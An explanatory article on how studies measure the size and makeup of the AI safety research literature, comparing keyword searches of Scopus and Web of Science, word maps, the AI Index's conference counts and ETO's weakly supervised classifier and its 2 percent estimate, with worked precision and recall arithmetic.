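# Classifying AI safety research from data: keyword counts, trained classifiers, citation clusters and topic models

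## What it takes to classify a research literature from data

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research through publication records, using paper counts, citations, authors and keywords. Researchers have used it since at least the 1960s to map scientific fields. In the past few years, several groups have applied it to AI safety, which in the broadest sense is research to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They want to know how big the field is compared with the rest of AI research, how fast it is growing, what it consists of and who works in it.

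All of that depends on knowing which papers are AI safety papers, and nobody keeps an official list. In an older field, a researcher can often start from a journal that everyone in the field recognises. *A recursive field-normalized bibliometric performance indicator* (2011), for example, started from one central journal in library and information science and added the 47 journals most strongly tied to it by co-citation (how often later work cites two journals together). It treated the 12,202 articles and reviews that those 48 journals published between 2000 and 2009 as the field.

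When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out to count AI safety research, it had to write its own definition. ETO explained in June 2023 that the field had no journal of record, no single category in the leading repositories and no accepted standard for what to include. The repositories still have no such category. arXiv, the preprint server where many AI researchers post their papers, lists 40 categories under *Computer Science*, and none is for safety. The machine learning category comes closest, since its description mentions robustness, explanation and fairness, but it also covers the rest of machine learning. A safety paper could just as well be filed under artificial intelligence, cryptography and security, or computers and society.

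CSET could train its cybersecurity model on subject tags that authors and editors had already attached to arXiv papers (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*). arXiv has no such tags for safety, so ETO had CSET staff label papers by hand.

On October 22, 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the peer-reviewed journal had opened for submissions. It will not do for AI safety what a central journal did for library science, at least at first, because its scope is deliberately narrow. In *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, the editors write that they will decline benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with model evaluations that bring no theoretical advance, and that for now they are unlikely to review work on ethics and governance. Much of what other people call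 safety research falls into these categories.

Other people's definitions of AI safety differ too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out what they call a simple and appealing account, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is much narrower, covering research on how AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe and on how to make that less likely. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, use the term mainly for technical work and call it a "fuzzy catch-all". A paper on removing racial bias from a credit-scoring model would count under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account and ETO's deliberately broad definition, but ordinarily not under the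 Future of Life Institute's. A legal paper on how liability rules could reduce AI accidents would count under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account but not Toner and Acharya's.

### Boundary and partition

Discussions of the field's size and shape often conflate two questions. The first is which papers count as AI safety papers, which sets the field's boundary. The second is how those papers divide into subfields such as interpretability and robustness, which gives a partition. In the library science study, 48 journals set the boundary, and a clustering algorithm then split those journals into three subfields.

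Evidence from biomedicine suggests that even a good partition of all of science may not contain a group that matches AI safety. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) tested how well citation clusters and text clusters recover the categories of MeSH, the controlled vocabulary that indexers use for medical literature. The branch that contains the names of scientific fields was among the worst recovered. The paper concludes that how scientists cite each other is only weakly related to how they define their fields. It also cites earlier work on invasive biology, in which a map of science had put the field's papers into clusters about particular species.

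The same thing can plausibly happen to safety research. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward learning, where a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. A paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning may land in a cluster about ordinary deep reinforcement learning that nobody would label as safety research.

Mistakes in selecting papers also affect how the papers are grouped. If the selection rule misses most interpretability work, no later algorithm will produce an interpretability group, and readers of the resulting map cannot tell that one is missing.

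### The procedure in six steps

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, describe the usual bibliometric workflow as a chain from query to corpus to clustering to descriptions. For studies of AI safety, it helps to divide the workflow into six steps: choose a corpus, select papers from it, measure how similar the papers are, divide them into groups, name the groups, and count. A person still has to make choices at each step. Someone who only wants to know how large the field is can skip measuring similarity, grouping and naming. The order can also change. Toner and Acharya started from a map that already divided the whole corpus into groups, then looked for the groups that held safety papers.

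A corpus is the collection of publication records that a study starts from. CSET's Merged Academic Corpus held over 260 million publications from six databases when Aiken and colleagues described it in 2024. It merges two records into one article if they match on title, abstract, citations or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) and on at least one other item, such as the year. A preprint and its conference version therefore usually count once, but may count twice if the researchers rewrote both the title and the abstract. A study may also limit its corpus by language, as ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* does by counting only articles with English titles and abstracts.

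This problem is worse in small corpora. *safety blogs*, a study of what the leading AI companies publish, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index only begins in 2023. A reader commenting on *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post about that study, pointed out that many of Anthropic's posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which the collection had apparently missed. The missing posts are mostly about safety, so leaving them out lowers the company's safety share and distorts the results more than a random gap would.

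The next step is to select the safety papers. A researcher can write a query (a search rule, usually a list of words and phrases), train a classifier (a model that labels each paper as relevant or not), or ask a language model to read each abstract. For their query, Toner and Acharya built a list of terms from three documents that summarise safety research. They kept "unsafe exploration" but dropped "distributional shift", meaning a change between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Distributional shift is a safety concern, but the phrase appears across many areas of machine learning and would have brought in too many unrelated papers.

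When a model does the classifying, what counts as safety research can depend on a threshold that is easy to overlook. For *safety blogs*, the analyst had a language model read each title and assign probabilities to safety, capabilities and other, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. A title at 51 percent therefore counted as one safety paper and a title at 49 percent as none. Summing the probabilities instead could have given a different total.

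A similarity measure scores how related two papers are. Two papers may score as similar because one cites the other, because they cite the same earlier work, or because they use similar words. *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters* (2022) lists both citations and wording as established bases for mapping science. Neither is correct in general, and researchers tend to choose a measure by looking at its results. The researchers in the library science study, for example, also tried co-citation for the clustering but chose another citation measure because its results were more satisfactory.

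A clustering algorithm then uses the similarities to divide the papers into groups. Most such algorithms have a resolution parameter, which a person sets to get a few large groups or many small ones. The library scientists arrived at three subfields after "some experimenting". Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, who rebuilt the corpora of 100 published reviews, adjusted the resolution until the algorithm returned as many groups as each review's human writers had reported. This is a sensible way to make a fair comparison, but it means the number of groups came from people, not the data. People also shape the result when they choose cut-offs before clustering. *Research at UNIS* (2014), a study of a university centre in Svalbard, dropped any keyword that appeared in fewer than four records, which left 395, and noted that lower thresholds could show more detail.

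The algorithm outputs numbered groups, which then need names. The Svalbard study named each group after the keyword with the highest product of frequency and link strength, though its analysts still thought that a detailed reading needed experts in the field. More often, a person reads a sample of each group and writes a label. Language models have started to do this job, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that they do it well when an algorithm has already fixed the groups, but unreliably when they have to work out the groups themselves. The names matter because most readers of a map will look at a label such as "robustness" and never at the papers under it.

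Counting papers also requires decisions. Toner and Acharya estimated from random samples what fraction of each candidate cluster was relevant, and discarded clusters below 40 percent. They then counted every paper in the remaining clusters, including irrelevant ones, and left out relevant papers in other clusters. They acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the brief as exploratory.

### What computation was supposed to add

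The older way to describe a field is for someone who knows it to write down categories and sort papers into them. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, lists topics such as value learning and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check). The researcher warns that the list is imperfect and probably biased towards the areas they know best. Experts can argue about what such categories mean, and the categories can include an important topic that almost nobody has published on yet, which clustering existing papers cannot do.

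The first advantage of the computational studies was scale, since no group of experts will read hundreds of millions of abstracts. Aiken and colleagues scored about 207 million publications against 1,108 fields of study, producing about 230 billion scores. Standard field taxonomies had not helped them much, because those taxonomies follow the traditional disciplines and AI spans several of them.

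Another hope was repeatability, which in practice holds only while the data stay the same. The same query on the same database should return the same papers, whereas two experts will draw up different taxonomies. But CSET's map changed so much between Toner and Acharya's analysis and its publication that the clusters they described no longer existed in their earlier form, and they had to give readers the closest matches in the new map.

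The most interesting promise was that an algorithm might find groups of papers nobody had specified in advance. Toner and Acharya required only 5 percent of a cluster's papers to contain one of their keywords, so a cluster could qualify on a handful of matches and bring in many related papers that used different terms, which a keyword search would have missed. But citation patterns can't show which groups are safety research. In this case, two people decided that by reading titles and abstracts.

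### Precision, recall and the base rate

Any way of drawing the boundary will misclassify some papers. A few standard measures describe these errors, and a small invented example is enough to define them.

Suppose careful readers who had agreed on a definition would find 50 safety papers in a corpus of 1,000 AI papers. The base rate, which is the fraction of papers that truly belong to the category, is then 5 percent. A classifier selects 59 papers from the corpus, of which 40 are safety papers and 19 are not.

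| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Not selected | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the fraction of the selected papers that belong: 40 of 59, or 68 percent. Recall is the fraction of the papers that belong which the method selects: 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the fraction of the papers that do not belong which the method selects by mistake: 19 of 950, or 2 percent. The safety share is the number of papers counted as AI safety divided by the number counted as AI, so 59 of 1,000, or 5.9 percent. The measured share follows from the other quantities:

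measured share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

With the numbers above this is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.059.

A false positive rate of 2 percent is nearly harmless at a base rate of 5 percent, but it distorts the results more when the category is rarer. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 papers from an earlier year were about safety. The same classifier finds 8 of them and wrongly selects 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20. Precision drops to 29 percent, and the measured share is 2.8 percent, almost three times the true share. Between the two years the true share rose fivefold, from 1 to 5 percent, but the measured share only doubled. For a rare category, precision in one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in another with a different base rate.

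Errors can also cancel out. A method that finds 30 of the 50 safety papers and wrongly selects 20 others gives the correct share of 5 percent, even though two in five of the papers it selected don't belong. That may be fine for estimating the size of the field, but it is a serious problem for anyone about to cluster the list into topics.

All these measures are calculated from the "safety papers" column, which depends on how safety research is defined. If the careful readers had used the Future of Life Institute's narrower definition, they might have found 5 safety papers instead of 50. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the broader definition would then have a precision of 10 percent.

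The measured safety share also depends on which papers someone decides to count as AI, because they make up the denominator. Suppose a looser rule adds 1,000 papers, say on medical imaging, none of them about safety. The classifier wrongly selects 20 of these, for a total of 79 out of 2,000. The measured share falls from 5.9 to 4.0 percent, even though the classifier has still found the same 40 real safety papers.

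## Keyword searches of publication databases

The most direct way to find safety papers is to search a publication database for words they are likely to contain. Three studies have tried to describe AI safety research as a whole this way. They kept 383, 608 and more than 3,000 papers, and the totals differ largely because the studies searched for different words and screened the results differently.

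### From query to word map

A query joins words and phrases with AND and OR. Quotation marks keep a phrase together, so "safe AI" does not match an abstract that has "safe" in one sentence and "AI" in another. An asterisk stands for any ending, so robust* matches "robust", "robustness" and "robustly". The researcher also chooses which parts of each record to search, usually the title, abstract and keywords. An all-fields search in Scopus, Elsevier's database of journals and conference proceedings, also covers each paper's references, so a paper can match because of a work it cites.

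The choice of database matters as much as the choice of keywords. Scopus and Web of Science mostly index peer-reviewed work, so searching them misses the forum posts and company reports in which much safety research first appears.

The researcher then removes duplicates and irrelevant matches, often by reading titles and abstracts and then full texts. This improves precision but not recall, because it cannot find papers that the query missed. Some researchers therefore add snowball sampling, in which they start from a few well-known papers and follow citations to others.

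Many studies then feed the records into VOSviewer, a free program that draws bibliometric maps. For a word map, the program drops terms that appear in too few papers and counts, for each remaining pair, the papers that contain both. Common words occur alongside almost everything, so it also corrects for how common each word is. In simplified form:

link strength = (papers with both terms × all papers) / (papers with the first term × papers with the second)

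In an invented collection of 400 papers, "adversarial" appears in 80, "attack" in 60 and "model" in 300. If 48 papers contain both "adversarial" and "attack", the link strength is 48 × 400 / (80 × 60) = 4, meaning the pair occurs four times as often as chance would produce. If 60 papers contain both "adversarial" and "model", the strength is only 60 × 400 / (80 × 300) = 1, although that pair occurs in more papers. The program puts strongly linked terms close together and sorts them into groups.

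The groups on such a map contain words, and a single abstract can have words in all of them. A large group contains many terms, but there may be few papers on the subject.

### Three searches for the same field

In the earliest of the three studies, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) of the University of Zagreb ran thirteen searches, each for one topic. They adjusted the wording of each search on Scopus until 90 percent of the sampled results were relevant, then ran the same searches on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They gave up on some topics, such as verifiability, because they could not find wording that gave mostly relevant results. The data cover 1985 to 2019.

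The study found strong growth since 2015, driven mainly by work on interpretability and explainability, and very little work on AI policy before 2018. It gives no total number of papers, but its list of common keywords shows a count of 3,052 for "machine learning", so it presumably covered at least that many.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, had an argument to test. They think that recent discussion ties AI safety too closely to existential risk, and they reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research to see what else it covers. On November 1, 2023, they finished searching the titles, abstracts and author keywords in Scopus and Web of Science. A paper had to match at least one term from each of these lists:

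- **AI:** AI, AGI, frontier AI, artificial intelligence, artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence, or machine, supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised or reinforcement learning.
- **Safety:** safe*, robust* or align*.
- **Life cycle:** design, develop*, architecture, model*, framework, system, deploy*, distribut*, data*, train*, fine-tun*, operat*, interact*, online, decomission*, remov*, eras* or delet*.

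The life-cycle list can't exclude much, since nearly every machine learning abstract mentions a model, data or a system.

They found 2,666 papers in the databases after removing duplicates, and another 117 through snowball sampling from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of these 2,783 papers, or 14 percent, dropping any that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or made a contribution that applied only to one narrow application. The number of publications among the 383 grows increasingly fast from 2016.

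The third query is much simpler. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" OR "safe AI". The study, published in a journal of Malaysia's Universiti Teknologi MARA, covers 608 documents from 1995 to June 20, 2025, more than half of them conference papers.

They report that 81.58 percent of these came out in the last five years, though the figure covers 496 documents from January 2021 to June 2025, about four and a half years. That share alone doesn't show a sudden boom, because a literature that had always grown by a steady 46 percent a year would give the same figure. The yearly counts do show a jump near the end, from 45 documents in 2022 to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024.

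### The three queries side by side

The table lists all thirteen Zagreb searches. The other two columns show any safety terms from the later queries that cover the same topic.

| Topic | Juric and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Azmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "AI safety" OR "safe AI" | safe* | "AI safety" OR "safe AI" |
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" | robust* | none |
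| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" | align* | none |
| Safe exploration | "AI" AND "safe exploration" | safe* | none |
| Distributional shift | "Artificial intelligence" AND "distributional shift" AND ("generalization" OR "safety") | none | none |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility | "AI" AND ("interruptibility" OR "corrigibility") AND "risk" | none | none |
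| Reward hacking | ("reward hacking" OR "wireheading" OR "reward tampering" OR "reward gaming") AND "AI" | none | none |
| Explainability | ("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "AI") AND "explainable" | none | none |
| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" | none | none |
| Fairness | ("AI" OR "algorithmic") AND ("bias" OR "fairness" OR "discrimination") AND "ethics" | none | none |
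| Privacy | "privacy" AND ("AI" OR "artificial intelligence") | none | none |
| AI ethics | Any one of "good AI", "friendly AI", "machine ethics" and "AI ethics"; or "risk" together with "superintelligence"; or "AI" together with "existential risk" | none | none |
| AI policy | "AI policy" OR "AI governance" | none | none |

Only the Zagreb search can find an interpretability paper that never mentions safety, robustness or alignment. The other two queries therefore could not easily have produced the finding that interpretability drove the field's growth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's set does include interpretability papers, but these had to contain one of the three safety words or be added through snowball sampling.

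The three words in their safety list also have other technical meanings. In statistics, a robust method is one that outliers do not upset. Biologists align protein sequences, and engineers use machine learning to make roads and factories safer. The researchers removed most of the unrelated papers by hand, but the statistical sense of "robust" seems to have affected the results. When they sorted the 383 papers by the kind of risk addressed, the largest category was noise and outliers. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. They take the overall pattern as evidence that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering safety work. That may be right, and the papers they kept did have to cite safety as a motive. Still, a search that uses "robust" and leaves out the Alignment Forum (an online forum for alignment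 research) was likely to find a lot of reliability engineering. The researchers acknowledge that they left out such forums and say that a truly comprehensive analysis would include them.

Their list of AI terms is incomplete too, omitting "deep learning", "neural network" and "language model". A paper on making neural networks robust to attack would not match unless it also contained "AI", "machine learning" or another listed term.

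The Zagreb searches use extra conditions to exclude irrelevant papers, which lowers recall somewhat. A technical paper on value alignment matches only if it contains the word "ethics", and a paper on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction from people) matches only if it contains "risk". Other parts of the searches are loose, such as the phrase "good AI", which matches any paper that describes "a good AI player" for a board game.

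The Zagreb keyword counts also suggest that the search results included a lot of general engineering. Besides machine learning, the keywords include classification (2,089), forecasting (1,289), decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). The technical journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, while the leading ethics journals had 32 each. Juric and colleagues suggest that fuzzy systems, which reason with vague categories such as "fairly hot", are gaining popularity as a complement to deep learning. A simpler possible explanation is the way the query worked. Researchers who build fuzzy systems have long cared about whether people can interpret the rules, and twelve of the thirteen searches covered all fields of a record. A fuzzy-systems paper with "interpretable" in its abstract could therefore match by citing a journal with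 "Artificial Intelligence" in its name.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 90 percent relevance figure. A paper on interpretable fuzzy rules is relevant to interpretability, so someone checking a sample could reasonably accept it. Whether it is AI safety research depends on how the field is defined, and the sampling did not test that definition.

The query from Azmi and colleagues mostly finds people who use the label "AI safety". Roman Yampolskiy, who has written about AI safety under that name for over a decade, is the most prolific author in their data, with 25 documents. His employer, the University of Louisville, also has 25, tying with Oxford for the most of any institution. DeepMind has seven. These rankings reflect who writes "AI safety" in abstracts that Scopus indexes more than who does the most safety research.

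### What the word maps found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made their map from the titles and abstracts of the 383 papers. They counted each term once per paper and kept terms that appeared at least 10 times and passed VOSviewer's relevance filter, which favours specific terms over general ones. The map had four groups:

- The largest was about people and society, with themes such as trust, accountability and health.
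- Another was about safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error without breaking set constraints.
- A third was about supervised learning, mostly classification, including older methods such as support vector machines and random forests.
- The last was about adversarial attacks and defences.

Azmi and colleagues mapped keywords instead, keeping those that appeared at least five times. They also found a group of ethics and governance terms and a group of technical terms, including adversarial attacks and robustness. But their map strongly links "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment", a theme that has no group of its own on the other map. This difference is consistent with the queries, because people who write about superintelligence often call their subject AI safety, whereas people who work on noisy training data usually don't. The two maps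 therefore give different impressions of how prominent existential risk is in the field, and anyone using either to judge that should check its query first.

Word maps also depend on how well the keywords have been cleaned. Azmi and colleagues say they merged synonyms, but their table of frequent keywords still lists "Reinforcement Learning" (66) separately from "Reinforcement Learnings" (38), and "Machine Learning" (47) separately from "Machine-learning" (32). It also includes "Article" (26), which looks like a document type rather than a topic. If the map used the same list, it shows reinforcement learning as two smaller topics.

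### Counting responsible AI at conferences

The most recent large keyword count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It found 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2025, up 19 percent from 1,278 in 2024; the 2019 count was 329. Four of the conferences cover AI in general (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS), and the other two, AIES and FAccT, specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

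Responsible AI is a broader category than safety. The report divides it into security and safety (641 papers), fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). These add up to 1,756, more than the total, because a paper can count under more than one heading. Without the security and safety category, the total would fall to between 880 and 1,115, depending on how many of its papers also count under other headings.

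The AI Index team selects papers by keyword. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, lists the keywords for the previous edition. The two editions report the same counts for 2023 and 2024, so the method has probably not changed much. The team searched conference websites and repositories for papers containing any of the keywords, and people then checked that each paper belonged in its category.

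The security list has fifteen terms, including "safety", "security", "attacks", "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and "fraud detection", but not "alignment" or "robustness". It would match a paper that uses a neural network to catch credit card fraud, though the human check should have removed that paper. It would miss a paper on reward hacking that mentions alignment but none of the listed terms, and the human check could not have added it. The transparency list similarly includes "causality", the subject of a large statistical literature that often has little to do with explaining AI systems.

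The two specialist conferences give a rough test of recall. FAccT is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, so nearly all its papers should count as responsible AI. The keyword method found 67 percent of them in 2025, and 55 percent of the papers at AIES. Some of the papers it missed may cover subjects outside the four categories, such as AI's effect on jobs, so the true recall is probably higher. But many authors at these conferences evidently don't use the expected words.

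The AI Index's count of responsible AI papers rose 3.9-fold between 2019 and 2024, while the number of Scopus documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" rose 6.4-fold, from 31 to 198. The two counts cover different publications, so the comparison is loose, but some of the increase in Scopus documents may have come from researchers adopting the AI safety label for work that they or others already did.

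### What one phrase can change

The query from Azmi and colleagues has only two phrases, so it is a good test of the effect of dropping one and searching only for "AI safety".

Their keyword table lists "AI Safety" on 223 documents and "Safe AI" on 50. A search of keywords alone for either phrase would have found between 223 and 273 documents, depending on how many carry both. Leaving out "safe AI" would have missed up to 18 percent of them. The effect on the full search, which also covers titles and abstracts, could be larger or smaller.

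Dropping "safe AI" would probably change the history of the field more than the total. The oldest document is a 1995 article titled "Safe AI—is this possible?", and the next is from 2011, so the field would appear to start sixteen years later unless the 1995 article's abstract or keywords also contain "AI safety". The study reports 132 citations a year, which is 3,971 citations divided by the 30 years since 1995. Without that article, which is one of 608 documents and has 10 citations, the rate would be 3,961 citations over 14 years, or 283 a year, more than double the reported figure.

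The phrase "safe AI" also seems to have matched the ninth most cited document by accident, because that paper is about a framework for explainable AI whose acronym is SAFE-AI. The list of most-cited documents also includes a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries, which matched one of the two phrases and was not removed in the cleaning step.

Adding terms has an even bigger effect. Azmi and colleagues found 74 documents up to the end of 2019. Juric and colleagues ran thirteen searches, one of them with exactly the same two phrases, and found at least 3,052 papers for the same period, over forty times as many. Some of that gap arises because Juric and colleagues searched all fields and more databases, but the published figures do not show how much.

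The results also depend on which fields the query searches. Only two of the twenty most-cited documents in the Scopus study have either phrase in their titles, and one of those is SAFE-AI. A search of titles alone would have missed the other eighteen.

### Can anyone check the result?

People who use keyword searches have a good reply to these criticisms because they publish their queries. Azmi and colleagues say they recorded their search terms, filters and thresholds so that others could reproduce the study or change its parameters. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise describe their approach as structured and reproducible. Anyone can read the terms and see what is missing, without access to a model or its training data, and most of the criticisms above come from doing so. Reading the queries also turns up harmless mistakes, such as "decomission*" in the printed life-cycle list, which would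 not match "decommissioning". This hardly matters because "model*" or "data*" would match the same papers.

The results of a keyword search are hard to reproduce. All three studies give the date of their search, which helps, but databases add and correct records, including for past years, so the same query may later return different papers. Rerunning the query also does not reproduce the screening, because two people applying the rule about stated motivation to 2,783 papers would probably not keep the same 383.

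The database search returned 2,666 papers, which is surprisingly few. Taken literally, the query matches any paper whose abstract mentions machine learning, something robust and a model. The narrower Zagreb searches had already found over 3,000 papers by 2019, although they looked at more fields. Running the query literally in 2023 should have returned far more, so there may have been another filter that the paper does not describe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh said they would release their code and list of selected papers after peer review, which would help to settle this.

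Aiken and colleagues call keyword queries practical but slow to develop, evaluate and maintain, and warn that they can become outdated. The Zagreb list from 2020 has no term for language models, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) or red teaming. Rerunning it today would give a consistent series but miss much of the recent work. Adding the new terms would catch that work, but the new counts would not be comparable with the published ones. The researcher would have to run the updated query over the earlier years as well, and even then some of the growth could come from new names for old problems.

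## A trained classifier and the 2 percent estimate

A classifier can avoid some of the problems of fixed word lists because it learns from examples which combinations of words mark a paper as relevant. ETO trained one for AI safety on its hand-labelled articles and ran it on the English-language AI articles in the Merged Academic Corpus. It publishes the results in the Research Almanac, a public dashboard of article counts by technology topic that opened in May 2023. ETO estimated that safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research, and news coverage such as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* brought the figure to a wider public.

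### What ETO counts as safety research

ETO defines AI safety research as research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition refers to real-world conditions because a system can do well in the laboratory and badly outside it, either because the data differ from its training data or because someone feeds it malicious inputs.

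When developers haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so it counts a credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates by race as failing at its intended function. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what the deployed system does, which excludes an article on how widespread AI might destabilise certain governments. Safety must also be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough.

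| Subject | Ordinarily counts | Ordinarily does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious inputs, noisy data, and data that differ from the training data | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Methods for explaining AI systems | |
| Bias and ethics | Unwanted bias in a system or its data; building a specific idea of fairness into a system | Arguments about which idea of fairness or ethics is right |
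| Goals | Alignment with human values; specifying rewards | |
| Testing and control | Testing, monitoring and verifying systems where people use them | |
| Governance | Measures that affect a system's side effects, such as training for users and developers | Most public policy research |
| Data | Data problems that directly affect how a deployed system behaves | Other work on producing data responsibly; most privacy-preserving machine learning |
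| Research about research | Reviews of the safety strengths and weaknesses of techniques | Research agendas, polls of researchers, bibliometric studies |
| AI as a tool | | Using AI against problems elsewhere, such as crime or cyber intrusions |

The definition covers many subjects but excludes articles whose argument or relevance to AI is unclear. Articles that mainly reframe a problem or set questions for later research are also less likely to count. This probably removes some work that people in the field consider central, because the field is young and they still disagree about what its problems are. But ETO includes research on AI systems that interact or coordinate well with people, which could cover a lot of ordinary robotics.

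ETO's count is larger than the keyword counts and also covers different topics. Juric and colleagues ran separate searches for privacy and AI policy, and ETO leaves out most of the research on both.

### Training on rough rules

ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus describes the procedure. A separate model, trained on arXiv's subject tags, first labels articles as about AI or not. It runs on articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. The safety classifier runs only on the articles labeled as AI. A law article about controlling AI systems might use few of the words common on arXiv and so never reach the safety classifier.

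To get examples, the team collected articles that might be about safety from the AI articles in the corpus and from recent safety-related conferences, workshops and open-source repositories. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and marked each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the ETO labels 75 percent of the time.

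A few thousand examples is not many for a model that has to judge more than a million articles, so ETO used weak supervision, in which people write rough labelling rules and a program combines them into training labels. Each rule, called a labelling function, returns "safety", "not safety" or nothing for an article. An invented rule might return "safety" whenever a title contains "adversarial examples", and another might return "not safety" whenever an abstract contains "intrusion detection". Both will sometimes be wrong. The program compares the rules' outputs over many articles, uses their agreements and disagreements to estimate each rule's accuracy, and gives the more accurate rules more weight. The combined label for an article might be an 85 percent probability that it is about safety.

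An ordinary classifier then learns from these combined labels, and it can learn to use words that the rules don't include. For example, if the articles that the rules mark as safety also tend to contain "saliency map", the classifier can learn to treat that phrase as a sign of safety research.

ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones. It used 15 percent of the data to develop rules, 15 percent to validate the result and 70 percent for training. It kept 83 rules, all of which met its minimum of 74 percent precision on the development data. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording, which are separate from the citation clusters on ETO's Map of Science. In the development data, 99 percent of articles got a label from at least one rule, the average article got about five labels, and 10.5 percent got conflicting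 labels. The final classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability.

Like the Zagreb keyword list, the classifier may be going out of date. ETO wrote its rules in 2023, and its log of major changes lists no retraining since. The classifier may still recognise papers on newer subjects by the older vocabulary they also use, but its recall is probably lower on recent papers than on those ETO tested.

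The rules that use dates could also distort the growth figures. ETO gives publication year as an example of a clue that might separate safety work from other work. If the final classifier can use the year, directly or through labels that depend on it, it may accept recent borderline articles more often than older ones. Some of the measured growth would then come from the rule. ETO does not list the classifier's features, so the size of this effect is unknown and could be close to zero.

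### What the published scores imply

On the validation set, ETO reports a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent for safety articles. It also reports F1, which combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for safety articles works out to 76.3 percent. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5 percent, which is the plain average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles. The F1 for the other articles must therefore be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7 percent.

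Together, these scores determine the make-up of the validation set, which ETO does not report. If the set has 100 safety articles, the classifier finds about 80 and misses 20. Those 80 are 73.1 percent of everything it selects, so it also wrongly selects about 29. An F1 of 88.7 percent on other articles means it correctly rejects about 195.

| | Safety articles | Other articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
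| Selected | 80 | 29 | 109 |
| Not selected | 20 | 195 | 215 |
| Total | 100 | 224 | 324 |

Safety articles made up about 31 percent of the validation set (100 of 324), and the classifier wrongly classified about 13 percent of the rest (29 of 224) as safety articles.

The classifier's 13 percent false positive rate can't hold across AI research as a whole. If it did, the classifier would have selected over 150,000 unrelated articles from the 1.2 million AI articles of 2017–2022, but ETO counted only about 30,000 safety articles in total.

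The likely reason is that the team built its labelled sample from articles that might be about safety, so the ones that weren't often resembled safety research, such as papers on general accuracy or the philosophy of fairness. Most AI articles are much easier to reject. A classifier will rarely mistake a paper on detecting crop disease from photographs for safety research.

The precision figure doesn't transfer to the full corpus either. Safety articles are rarer there, which lowers precision, but the other articles are easier to reject, which raises it. These effects might roughly cancel out, but the published scores don't show whether they do. Recall may be lower outside the sample, because some labelled articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops, where authors tend to use the expected words.

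The validation set was also fairly small. If the 15 percent split applied evenly to the labelled articles, it had about 420 articles, including 130 on safety. With a sample that size, sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 73 to 87 percent.

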